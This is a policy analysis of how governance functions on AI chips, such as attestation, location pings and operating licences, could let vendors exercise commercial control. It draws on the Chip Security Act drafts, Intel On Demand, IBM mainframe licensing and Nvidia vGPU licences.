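# Vendor misuse of AI chip governance hardware for lock-in and commercial control

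## What governance hardware does and who holds the keys

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that data centres use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts their export to China and some other countries, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Governance hardware means functions in or around an AI chip that let an outside party check or enforce rules about the chip's location, owner or use. The simplest form lets a chip prove its identity and approximate location. Stronger forms would stop a chip from working when it lacks permission.

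The vendor, the company that designs and sells the chip, would build most of these functions and normally controls the signing keys behind them. A key that lets a regulator rely on a location report could also let the vendor charge for a feature, block a resale or shut out a rival's product for commercial gain. Most of the evidence on that risk comes from comparable commercial systems, where sellers keep some control after the sale, not from proven misuse of governance hardware.

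### One chip from factory to data centre

At the factory, an AI chip can receive a private key, which is a secret number that no other chip shares. The key is stored in the root of trust, a protected part of the chip that its other security checks rely on. The vendor then signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. To test the chip's identity, another computer sends it a fresh random number. The root of trust signs that number with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

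ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the private key as impossible to extract, though GeoComply sells location checks and so has a commercial interest in this claim. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. A decoy computer in Malaysia could then use it to respond to location checks in place of a chip that had gone to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint based on measurable quirks of the individual device, and they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. If the method worked at scale, it could also reduce the vendor's control over chip identity, because it would not depend on a key that the vendor had certified.

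A chip must load firmware, its low-level software, before it can do any work. Signed firmware runs only if it carries a valid digital signature from an approved party, normally the vendor. At start-up, a small program fixed in the silicon computes a digest of the firmware file (a short number that changes if anyone alters the file) and checks the vendor's signature on it. This keeps out malicious code, but it also lets whoever holds the signing key decide what the chip can do, and change that after the sale by issuing a new version. The operator, the company that owns or runs the chips, can sometimes decline an update but can't write a replacement. The firmware signing key matters most for commercial control because firmware carries out nearly all the other functions.

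Once the chip is in its rack in Malaysia, the operator or a tenant may want proof that it is genuine and runs unaltered software. The chip can provide this through remote attestation, in which it sends another computer a signed report of its identity and software state. To produce the report, the chip measures its own firmware, adds a random number from the other computer so that nobody can replay an old report, and signs the result. The party that checks the report, called the verifier, compares the measurements with a list of approved versions and decides whether the report passes. An operator can run its own verifier, but it will usually still need the vendor's certificates and list.

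Location checks build on the same signature. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports researcher Erich Grunewald's description of the method. A "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets its reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, and the nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 km away. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion also delays signals. The check can therefore rule out a prohibited location or give an inspector a lead, but it can't prove smuggling on its own.

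A chip can report its location without the report affecting whether it runs, but the two could be linked. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an industry source describes a security processor that includes authenticated network measurements in the boot process. With little further change, such a chip could be made to start only in approved places.

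The chip also produces telemetry, which is data such as power use, utilisation and errors that a machine sends to another party. Usage metering is a narrower measurement of how long the chip has run or how much it has computed. A limit on large training runs would need this kind of figure, and so would hourly billing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, notes that chips already transmit temperature and power readings and argues that costs should be low because adding location takes little technical change. Sending location this way also means that compliance data and commercially useful data may leave a customer's building through the same channel.

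The most intrusive function is the operating licence, a signed permission that usually expires. Without a valid licence, a chip stops or slows down. In export control, such licences are still only a proposal. Reuters reported an early plan by Representative Bill Foster to stop unlicensed chips from booting, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* anticipated that regulators could one day lock or throttle chips remotely.

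Control over these functions usually divides as follows, though products differ.

| Function | Who holds the key | Who can change the rule | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | The chip holds its private key; the vendor holds the key that certifies it | The vendor, which decides what counts as genuine | Anyone allowed to send the chip a challenge |
| Signed firmware | The vendor | The vendor, through an update | The operator, and any verifier |
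| Remote attestation | The chip signs; the vendor certifies | The verifier sets the pass mark; the vendor lists approved firmware | The verifier and whoever it informs |
| Location check | The chip signs; the server's owner controls the landmark | The regulator sets the permitted places; the server's owner sets the timing threshold | The server's owner and the regulator |
| Telemetry and metering | Whoever runs the collection service | Whoever writes the collection software, often the vendor | The operator, and the vendor if it hosts the service |
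| Operating licence (proposed) | The issuer: a regulator, the vendor or both | The issuer | The issuer and the operator |

Of the functions in the table, location tracking is where policy could most easily move control away from the vendor. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a Georgetown University policy research group, judges timed pings backed by physical inspections the most feasible approach but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. The study recommends that a trusted, government-certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Even then, the vendor would normally keep the firmware key.

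### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. The text has since become longer and less strict. A detailed later version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding to the annual defence bill in late June 2026. It covers exported chips for AI data centres and the computers that contain them, but not chips inside the United States.

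Under the June text, each covered product would need a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. The mechanism need not be in the chip. The definition includes periodic on-site audits or inventories, and timed pings through a trusted landmark server. It also includes periodic attestations, which here are company statements rather than reports signed by a chip. A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable would confirm that all the chips are accounted for. Commerce could also accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the product, and could vary the requirement by region and by company.

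Under the attestation option, Commerce must find that the US-headquartered company or its subsidiaries keep continuous and secure control over the chips' operation and disposal, and over any repair the company does or directly supervises. That company might well be an American cloud provider rather than the vendor. Still, a public rule like this could favour supervised repair over independent workshops even if no vendor added terms of its own.

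Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations and one year to issue a final rule. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and at the end of December 2027. Commerce would review possible enhancements within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that, and could require them up to two years after completing a review. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, provided it met further conditions and notified Congress.

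The June text weakens the duty to report diversion or tampering. Cotton's 2025 bill required Commerce to make export licence holders promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, so Commerce could leave it out. If Commerce included one, a report would instead be due when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone astray, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This suits how pings work, but it would also cover innocent failures, and a company that must explain each failure has a reason to collect more data than the chip's location.

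The June text goes further than its predecessor on record-keeping. Commerce could verify ownership and location, and could keep a record of each covered product's location and current end-user. The 2025 bill let Commerce demand the necessary information from holders of export licences or other authorisations. Huizenga's amendment extends that power to anyone involved in a product's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer, which includes chip designers. A vendor could therefore have a legal reason to find out who uses its chips, including those sold through a distributor, which it would otherwise be unable to track.

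Very little in this text would stop a vendor from going beyond that. Under one clause, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch (a remote off switch) or geofencing (limiting a chip to set places). Another clause does the same for location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Both clauses concern what the law directs Commerce to require, and neither forbids a vendor from choosing to build a kill switch or selling one as a compliance feature.

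In its proposed rules, Commerce would have to seek public comment on how companies should share information securely and address foreign privacy laws. When developing enhanced mechanisms, it would have to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. No clause limits a vendor's commercial use of the data it collects. The text lists better "global inventory management" among the possible benefits that Commerce should analyse, which suggests that the drafters expected companies to make some commercial use of the system.

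### Law, proposal and current practice

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but it is unclear whether that bill included Huizenga's wording. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's bill would include the Act. By late August the Act was in the Senate's version, and *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) described conservative groups pressing House leaders to keep it in the final text against opposition from the White House and the tech industry. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), written in mid-October, used the bills passed by the full House and the Senate Armed Services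 Committee.

Negotiators were still at work in November. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected a final text in December. On 3 December, Political Wire relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). That improves the Act's chances, but the wording could still change. The version that a House committee passed in March required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026), whereas Huizenga's text ties verification to whatever Commerce recommends.

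Existing law mostly restricts whom companies may supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that licences for chip sales to China require the licensee to identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that rules the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The Chip Security Act would add a general duty to secure exported AI chips with some means of verification.

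On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records feed government audits. The verification serves a public purpose, but the requirement to use this particular tool comes from Nvidia.

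### A test for commercial misuse

Commercial misuse of governance hardware occurs when a vendor uses a function justified by a public rule to raise revenue, exclude rivals or restrict customers beyond what the rule requires. Profit or inconvenience alone does not make a practice misuse. For example, a vendor that charges customers the actual cost of a mandatory location check is not misusing the hardware, because it is only passing on the cost of regulation.

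The main difficulty is deciding what a rule requires. One test is whether CSET's certified third party would impose the same restriction if it held the vendor's keys and had no chips to sell. Suppose an operator wants to resell its GPUs. The third party would refuse to register a buyer in a prohibited country, because that enforces the export rule. It would have no reason to turn away an approved buyer in Germany until someone paid the vendor a percentage of the sale price, since that does nothing for export control. Or suppose a vendor collects daily location reports together with utilisation figures, and its sales staff use the figures to estimate how much more a customer would pay at renewal. Collecting the location reports passes the test, but using the utilisation figures this way fails it, even if the vendor gathered both through one lawful channel.

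Ordinary product pricing falls outside the definition of misuse. A vendor may sell a cheaper chip with part of its circuitry switched off, state this in the contract and offer to switch the rest on for a fee. Customers may dislike the arrangement, and competition law may restrict it in some markets, but the buyer knew the terms and the vendor did not use a public rule as an excuse. The arrangement still falls outside the definition if the vendor enforces it with the same root of trust and firmware key that a governance function would use.

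Even when a vendor discloses a term, a buyer may accept it only to get the chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the hardware supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped customers get approval for GPUs. That decision is sensible and isn't evidence of misuse by Nvidia, but it shows how a public rule can make it harder for a customer to refuse a vendor's terms. A vendor could take advantage of this by adding unrelated commercial terms.

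Some restrictions will have both a real security reason and a commercial benefit. Blocking other companies' firmware, for example, keeps out both tampered code and competitors. It is useful to compare such restrictions with the alternatives. If the vendor could meet the rule about as well by approving rival firmware after an independent review, a total ban goes further than the rule requires. This comparison depends on a reasonably precise rule, and the June text leaves much of the detail to regulations that Commerce has not yet written.

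## Paying to switch on features already in the chip

Feature activation, in which a buyer pays to unlock circuits already in the chip, closely resembles an operating licence in design. A well-documented example is Intel On Demand, originally called Software Defined Silicon. It applied to central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a server, not to AI chips. It was not based on a public rule, so it was ordinary pricing rather than misuse. It is still useful evidence because Intel combined a signed licence for each chip, a usage meter and attestation in one commercial product and published much of the design.

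### What Intel locked and how it charged

Intel's On Demand covered the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors. The ordinary cores worked from the first day. Most of the locked features were accelerators, circuits that take over one kind of work from the cores. Lenovo Press (2023) lists how much of each feature an upgrade could unlock on the fourth generation, and Intel's product page lists an additional storage feature for the fifth.

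| Feature | What it does | What an upgrade could unlock |
|---|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Encrypts, decrypts and compresses data | Up to 4 accelerators |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Manages queues of work and shares it out | Up to 4 accelerators |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves data between memory, storage and network | Up to 4 accelerators |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database and analytics queries | Up to 4 accelerators |
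| Software Guard Extensions | Isolates chosen code and data in encrypted memory | 512 GB of protected memory |
| Virtual RAID on CPU (fifth generation) | Combines several drives, for example to survive the failure of one | One of three licence levels |

Software Guard Extensions is itself a security function, so Intel was already charging separately for some security.

Server makers sold most of the accelerators in bundles. Every processor in a Lenovo server also had to have the same On Demand features, so the owner of a two-processor machine couldn't upgrade just one.

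The best argument for the scheme is that it let customers put off deciding whether to buy a feature. According to Fischer in *Intel On Demand*, QuickAssist had previously come only with particular processors, so customers had to know before ordering whether they would need it. With On Demand, they could buy a processor with QuickAssist switched off and activate it two years later by loading a file.

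Intel offered two ways to pay. Under the activation model, the customer paid once for a licence, either with the original order or after delivery. Under the consumption model, the customer paid for use. Intel ran the service with hardware and cloud companies, so a customer would usually have dealt with one of them rather than with Intel. HPE and phoenixNAP offered only the consumption model, Supermicro offered only the activation model, and Lenovo offered both.

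### From payment to a working feature

Suppose a company wants to add QuickAssist to a Lenovo server it already runs. Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024) describes the steps the customer takes, and documentation from Intel (2022) and the Linux kernel (2022) explains what happens inside the processor.

The company first reads the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), a 64-bit number that identifies one particular processor. It then orders the feature, and Lenovo emails it an authorisation code, which is proof of payment but can't unlock the feature. The company enters the code, the PPIN, and the server's model and serial number on Lenovo's website, which generates an activation key for that processor. Installing the key on a different processor fails with an error message about the PPIN.

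Before the processor can accept a licence, software must write an authentication key certificate to non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The certificate identifies whose signature the processor should trust. The licence arrives in a signed file that Intel calls a capability activation payload, which contains a licence number, the PPIN and short codes for the features to unlock. The processor checks the payload against the certificate and, if it passes, changes its own configuration. The feature becomes fully available only after a cold reboot, in which the server loses power completely and starts again.

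Intel's documentation describes the licence key as belonging to the original equipment manufacturer (OEM), the company that builds the server. The processor stores only a digest of the key. This suggests that a chip designer can let another company hold a licence key while keeping control of the firmware that checks it. A regulator could hold a key in the same way.

After the restart, software can read a state certificate from the processor, which lists the licences it holds. Lenovo asks customers to upload this certificate so that its records match the hardware, but uploading it is optional.

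Several limits make the system harder to attack. The processor counts failed attempts to load a certificate or a payload, with a separate failure threshold for each between power cycles. It also caps successful changes between power cycles. The memory that holds the licences can accept only a certain number of updates in total, and the processor raises warning flags at 50, 75 and 90 per cent of that number. If a processor runs out of room for another licence, Lenovo tells the customer to contact support.

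If a processor fails, the customer can move its features to the replacement by entering the old and new PPINs on Lenovo's site, selecting the features and downloading a new key. Intel's licence format allows this because each licence has its own number, which the issuer can track from one CPU to another. But even a customer who has paid once for permanent activation depends on the company that issues keys whenever the licence has to move. Lenovo also warns that customers who need a part replaced often don't know they have these keys or how to reapply them.

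A feature that stays on its original processor depends much less on the vendor. Its licence is stored in the processor's own memory, so the feature should keep working even if Intel and Lenovo shut down the websites and stop issuing keys.

### How the meter makes a bill checkable

For the consumption model, the processor keeps a second record, the meter certificate. It contains the PPIN, a master counter that runs while the processor has power, and a separate counter for each bundle of features. By default, the counters count seconds. If the master counter rises by 2,592,000, which is 30 days, and the QuickAssist counter rises by 259,200, QuickAssist has run for three days, or a tenth of the time, and the provider can bill for those three days.

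The customer controls the server that reads the meter, so it might edit the figures. Attestation makes such edits detectable. The processor can sign a digest of the memory that stores the meter certificate, and another of the memory that stores the state certificate. If the customer changed 259,200 to 25,920 in the copy it sent to the provider, the digest of that copy would not match the signed one.

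Intel built the exchange on SPDM, an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity and software state. In Intel's design, the root of trust in the server that houses the processor sends the challenge. Passing the signed result to a remote verifier would be a small further step. A regulator would need much the same arrangement to get a trustworthy count of how long a chip had run.

### Which steps a governance licence would share

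| Step | Intel On Demand | Operating licence for export control |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the chip | PPIN, with a device certificate for attestation | Much the same |
| Check the permission | The chip tests the signature on the activation payload | The same |
| Tie the permission to one chip | The payload contains the PPIN | The same |
| Set the terms | Feature codes, with a one-time or metered licence | An expiry date, and perhaps an owner or place |
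| Take effect | After a full power cycle | At start-up, and again at expiry |
| Report the result | State certificate | The same |
| Measure use | Seconds for each feature bundle | Seconds, or an amount of computation |
| Act without a valid licence | The feature stays off and the cores keep working | The whole chip stops or slows down |

The signature check, the link to one chip and the signed report would carry over to governance licences almost unchanged. This is good evidence that such licences are technically feasible, at least for controlling ordinary customers. It is weaker evidence that they would stop smugglers, who may have physical access to the chips and a strong reason to break them. An On Demand customer who cheated would have saved a fee and risked its relationship with a supplier.

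Making licences expire would need new design work. Intel's published licence format has no field for an end date or a location, and the documented commands include none for revoking a licence remotely. To stop at expiry, a chip would need a clock that its operator couldn't turn back and a rule for handling any job still running. Frequent renewal could also wear out the memory if each new licence used one of its limited updates. A designer could avoid this by keeping short-term licences in ordinary memory, but then the chip would need a new licence after every loss of power.

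The overlap makes commercial misuse easy. A payload that can list several feature codes could hold both a government permission to run and a set of paid features. Suppose an operator in Germany has an approved export licence but disputes a $200,000 bill for unlocking an accelerator. If the vendor issues both permissions in one file, it could delay the whole file until the operator pays. CSET's certified third party would renew the permission to run and leave the accelerator locked, so a vendor that withheld the permission to run would be misusing it. Intel had no such power over On Demand customers, because their processors still worked without a paid licence.

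### From a $50 upgrade to an archived repository

Intel had tried the idea before. In 2010 it launched the Upgrade Service for a cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6951. According to TechPowerUp, a buyer could pay $50 to unlock an extra megabyte of cache (fast memory on the chip) and Hyper-Threading, which lets each core run two streams of instructions at once. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* gives the model as the G6950 but describes the same service.

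The server version became public through Linux. On 24 September 2021, Box, an Intel engineer, submitted a driver that would let Linux pass certificates and activation payloads to the processor (*Documentation*, 2021). The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected to the engineering, partly because the code could attach itself to any system that loaded it, which he called dangerous. He also suggested building it on a different part of the kernel, the auxiliary bus. They did not discuss whether customers should have to pay for circuits they already owned.

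On 1 February 2022, Box resubmitted the driver, which used the auxiliary bus (*Intel Software Defined Silicon*, 2022). It became part of Linux 5.18 that May. In November, Box added support for reading the meter (*platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, 2022). Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported that this work and the new On Demand name would arrive in Linux 6.2.

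The Linux developers probably couldn't have stopped the scheme by rejecting the driver. Lenovo's customers could install keys through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration. Intel's interface also reserves a path for such a controller, which works outside the operating system. Similarly, choosing its own operating system would not give an operator control over what the firmware in governance hardware enforces.

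Intel has very likely abandoned On Demand. It archived the scheme's public repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, making the repository read-only, though anyone can still copy the code. Phoronix found that Intel had also removed most of the On Demand documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. HotHardware reports that Xeon 6, the next generation of processors, lacks the feature.

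The reasons are much less certain. TechRadar blames customers, particularly cloud companies, for refusing to pay for capabilities already in the processors, and notes that Intel gave little public explanation. Tom's Hardware reports similar complaints that Intel wanted customers to pay twice, but says it is unclear whether On Demand ever took off. These accounts are plausible, since a company that buys processors by the hundred thousand can bargain or turn to a rival, but they are inferences by journalists. They don't show whether customers objected to the principle of paying to unlock features already in the chip or had more ordinary reasons, such as high prices or little need for the accelerators.

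The procedure may also have put customers off, though no source establishes how much it mattered. A company with 10,000 two-processor servers would have needed to match 20,000 PPINs with 20,000 licences, restart every machine and repeat some of the work after each processor failure. Software can automate most of this, but it is still extra work for a feature that a competing processor might include in its price.

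### Why IBM's version has lasted

IBM has used a similar arrangement for more than two decades on its mainframes, the large, very reliable computers that many banks and airlines use to process transactions. IBM often ships a mainframe with more processors than the customer has paid to use, and low-level software that IBM licenses to the customer controls how many are active.

A customer can activate more processors permanently, without waiting for new hardware or shutting the machine down. It can also rent extra capacity by the day, for example to get through the holiday shopping season. A third option, Capacity Backup, lets the customer keep processors in reserve and switch them on if a disaster disables another site.

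A likely reason for the difference is that mainframe customers gain something from the lock. Much mainframe software costs more when the machine has more active capacity, so leaving a processor off can save its owner money every month. Demand also has large, predictable peaks, and a bank that needs another processor for three days would not want to install and then remove one. Leaving a Xeon accelerator off offered no comparable saving beyond the activation fee. Mainframe customers also have few alternatives, because programs written for IBM's machines are expensive to move elsewhere, so the long life of IBM's scheme doesn't prove that customers consider the prices fair.

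A vendor's control can extend to the kind of work a processor runs. IBM's "specialty engines" are physically the same processors as its general-purpose ones, but IBM sells them at a lower price and restricts them to certain work, such as running Linux or parts of a database. In 2009 a Texas company, Neon Enterprise Software, began selling zPrime, a program that moved ordinary work onto the specialty engines so that customers could run more of it at the lower price. IBM warned that using zPrime could breach customers' licence terms. Neon sued, IBM countersued, and in 2011 Neon withdrew the product as part of a settlement.

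No court decided who was right. IBM could fairly argue that customers had bought the cheaper engines on known terms. Neon's customers owned processors that could do the work but faced legal risk if they used them for it. An AI chip vendor could restrict workloads in the same way, and Nvidia already enforces licences for some uses of its GPUs.

### When locking helps buyers and when it harms them

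A vendor that locks features on a finished chip can offer a discount to buyers who wouldn't pay the full price, without giving the same discount to those who would. *Damaged Goods* (1996), by the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, shows that this practice can leave some people better off and nobody worse off, even though the vendor has already paid to make the locked circuits. Its examples include Intel's 486SX, a processor on which Intel disabled the built-in maths unit, and a laser printer that IBM deliberately slowed from ten pages a minute to five.

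In a hypothetical market, a vendor faces 100 high-value buyers and 100 low-value buyers, each of whom wants one chip. Every chip costs $3,000 to make, locked or not, and no rival sells anything similar. A high-value buyer values the full chip at $10,000 and the locked one at $6,000. A low-value buyer values the locked chip at $5,000.

If the vendor sells both versions, it can charge at most $5,000 for the locked chip. A high-value buyer could take that offer too and come out $1,000 ahead, because the locked chip is worth $6,000 to it. The vendor must leave it at least as large a gain on the full chip, which limits the price to $10,000 − $1,000 = $9,000. The vendor's profit is then:

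100 × ($9,000 − $3,000) + 100 × ($5,000 − $3,000) = $600,000 + $200,000 = $800,000

Whether this is good for buyers depends on what the vendor would do if it couldn't lock chips. Suppose first that a low-value buyer values the full chip at $6,400. The vendor could sell only to the high-value group at $10,000, for a profit of 100 × $7,000 = $700,000, or to everyone at $6,400, for a profit of 200 × $3,400 = $680,000. It would sell only to the high-value group, and low-value buyers would get no chips. Compared with that outcome, locking raises the vendor's profit by $100,000 and leaves each high-value buyer $1,000 better off. Low-value buyers are no worse off, since they pay exactly what the locked chip is worth to them.

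Now suppose a low-value buyer values the full chip at $6,800. Selling to everyone at that price earns 200 × $3,800 = $760,000, which is more than $700,000, so without locking every buyer would get a full chip, and high-value buyers would each gain $3,200. The vendor still prefers to lock because locking earns $800,000, but high-value buyers then gain only $1,000 each.

Total welfare is the vendor's profit plus the buyers' gains, where each buyer's gain is what the chip is worth to that buyer minus the price.

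| | Low-value buyers value the full chip at $6,400 | | Low-value buyers value the full chip at $6,800 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **No locking** | **Locking** | **No locking** | **Locking** |
| Vendor's profit | $700,000 | $800,000 | $760,000 | $800,000 |
| High-value buyers' gain | $0 | $100,000 | $320,000 | $100,000 |
| Low-value buyers' gain | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total welfare | $700,000 | $900,000 | $1,080,000 | $900,000 |

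In the $6,800 case, the net loss is $180,000 because each of the 100 low-value buyers has a chip worth $5,000 to it instead of one worth $6,800. The vendor gains $40,000 and high-value buyers lose $220,000.

With these numbers, locking reduces welfare only in a fairly narrow range, when low-value buyers value the full chip at between $6,500 and $7,000. Above $6,500, the vendor would sell to everyone without locking, because 200 × $3,500 = $700,000. Above $7,000, selling the full chip to everyone earns more than $800,000, so the vendor has no reason to lock anything. Below $6,500, locking increases welfare. To tell which case it faced, a regulator would need to know what the vendor would have sold without locking, and at what price. It couldn't learn this by examining a locked chip.

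Feature activation lets the vendor produce both versions from one stock of chips. It sells every chip locked for $5,000 and charges $4,000 to unlock it, so the full version still costs $9,000. In the $6,400 case, unlocking is worth $1,400 to a low-value buyer and costs the vendor almost nothing. The vendor still won't sell it for $1,400, because high-value buyers would then also pay only $6,400 for the full chip, and profit would fall to $680,000. This helps explain the complaint that On Demand customers had to pay twice, since the fee is based on what the feature is worth to the most eager buyers rather than on the cost of providing it.

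These calculations assume that buyers know both prices before they choose. If the contract doesn't fix the price of unlocking, the vendor can raise it after a customer has installed thousands of chips and written software for them. Even then, a high-value buyer that refuses to unlock a feature keeps a chip worth $6,000 to it. If the chip instead stopped working when an operating licence expired, the same buyer would lose the full $10,000, so a vendor that controlled renewal could demand up to that amount or the cost of replacing the chip, whichever was lower.

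## Licence servers and workload limits on graphics processors

Nvidia already sells licences that can lapse and leave a GPU almost idle until the customer renews them. They apply to virtual machines (VMs), which are software imitations of computers. A data centre can run many VMs on one physical server, and Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software gives each VM all or part of a real GPU. A VM normally borrows its vGPU licence from a licence server and must keep contacting that server, whereas a permanent Intel On Demand activation stays in the processor. No public rule requires vGPU licences, so they are ordinary pricing, but they work much like a proposed operating licence, and customers already run AI chips under them.

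### How a virtual machine gets and keeps its licence

The customer buys licences and puts them in a pool on a licence server, which Nvidia can host in its cloud or the customer can run in its own building. An administrator copies a configuration file to each VM so that the VM can find the server. When the VM starts, its GPU works at full capability and the VM requests a licence. If the pool has one free, the VM borrows it until shutdown. Nvidia also lets graphics customers tie the loan to a user's login, so that a machine nobody is using doesn't take up a licence.

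A borrowed licence expires, so the VM has to keep renewing it. Nvidia's *Licensing* includes a sample status report for an H100, one of the company's data-centre AI chips. The report, from the afternoon of 17 June 2025, shows a licence that expires the next morning.

The effect of not having a licence depends on the product and on whether the VM ever had one. CUDA, in the table below, is Nvidia's software for general computation on its GPUs.

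| Situation | Time at full capability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A compute VM gets no licence when it starts | 20 minutes | Compute performance falls to an idle level |
| A licensed compute VM loses contact with the server | 7 days by default with Nvidia's cloud server; adjustable with the customer's own | Performance degrades until the VM gets its licence back |
| A graphics VM gets no licence when it starts | 20 minutes | A cap of 15 frames per second and slower CUDA; after 24 hours, 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working |

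The graphics figures come from the version 16 edition of Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, and a November 2025 edition has the same 20-minute and 24-hour stages. For compute, full capability returns as soon as the VM acquires a valid licence.

Slowing a GPU disrupts AI training more than office work. An office worker can still finish an email when the screen drops to 15 frames per second, but the GPUs in a large training job exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest. One unlicensed VM slowed to an idle level can therefore hold up hundreds of others that have valid licences.

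### What the licences cost

The compute licence comes with AI Enterprise, Nvidia's package of AI software and technical support. Nvidia's *Pricing* lists the package at $4,500 per GPU for one year, $13,500 for three and $18,000 for five. A perpetual licence with five years of support costs $22,500 per GPU. Eligible universities and start-ups pay a quarter of these prices. In the public cloud the price is $1 per GPU-hour, or $8,760 for a year of constant use, so the annual subscription is cheaper for a GPU used more than 4,500 hours a year.

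Nvidia includes a software subscription with some chips. The subscription lasts five years with each H200 NVL and with the PCIe and NVL versions of the H100, and three years with the A800 40GB Active. Complete DGX systems from the Hopper generation also include the software, but buyers of DGX systems from the newer Blackwell generation have to purchase it separately.

An included subscription is tied to one card. It starts 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server maker, and the customer can't change that date. If a card takes nine months to reach its data centre, about six months of the subscription will already have passed.

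Nvidia's graphics licences are much cheaper than its compute licence, AI Enterprise. In April 2025 it listed annual prices of $10 for virtual applications, $50 for a virtual PC and $250 for a virtual workstation. AI Enterprise doesn't cover these, according to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum to the question *Does NVIDIA AI Enterprise include vWS, vPC, or vApps licenses*. A customer with an H200 NVL and five years of AI Enterprise would still have to buy a workstation licence to run professional graphics on the same chip. Like IBM with its specialty engines, Nvidia is charging according to the work the processor does. Some rivals don't charge separately for virtualisation, which limits Nvidia's power to do this.

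### Where Nvidia relies on the contract

Software enforces only some of these licences. If a customer assigns a whole GPU to one VM for workstation graphics, the software slows the VM when it has no licence. If the VM uses that GPU for ordinary PC applications, only the contract obliges the customer to pay, and the customer doesn't need a licence server. For virtual applications, each concurrent user needs a licence, but in one common arrangement the software checks for only one, and only the contract requires the others. In contract-only deployments, Nvidia's status command shows the product as licensed even when the machine hasn't borrowed a licence, so an auditor couldn't use it as proof of payment.

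Nvidia's AI Enterprise package requires a licence for every GPU in a server that hosts any of its software, but Nvidia describes software enforcement only for vGPU compute machines. A company that trains models on whole GPUs with other software shouldn't need the licence server. The vGPU system is therefore good evidence of what Nvidia can build and sell, but it doesn't let Nvidia switch off most of the world's AI chips.

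The best-known purely contractual restriction covers GeForce, Nvidia's range of gaming cards. Around New Year 2018, Nvidia added a clause to the licence for its GeForce and Titan software that forbids "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing (The Register, 2018). Companies could no longer use gaming cards for machine learning in data centres without breaking the licence, so they had to buy more expensive chips such as the Tesla V100. Nvidia said it had not designed the gaming cards for data centres. Many observers thought it wanted to protect sales of its similar but costlier products, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. Both explanations could be true, but heat and reliability problems don't explain why Nvidia let miners run the same cards in data centres.

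Nvidia can enforce the data-centre clause because its cards need a driver to work. It sells the card outright but only licenses the driver, and the licence ends automatically if the customer breaks its terms. Nvidia may also suspend the licence while the customer takes part in any legal proceeding against the company. A customer that sued over the clause could therefore lose the right to use the driver before a judge or arbitrator heard the case.

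Nvidia still has to detect breaches of its terms, and some customers have risked being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions buyers who broke the terms by linking large numbers of gaming cards for AI training.

### Turning a contract term into a technical limit

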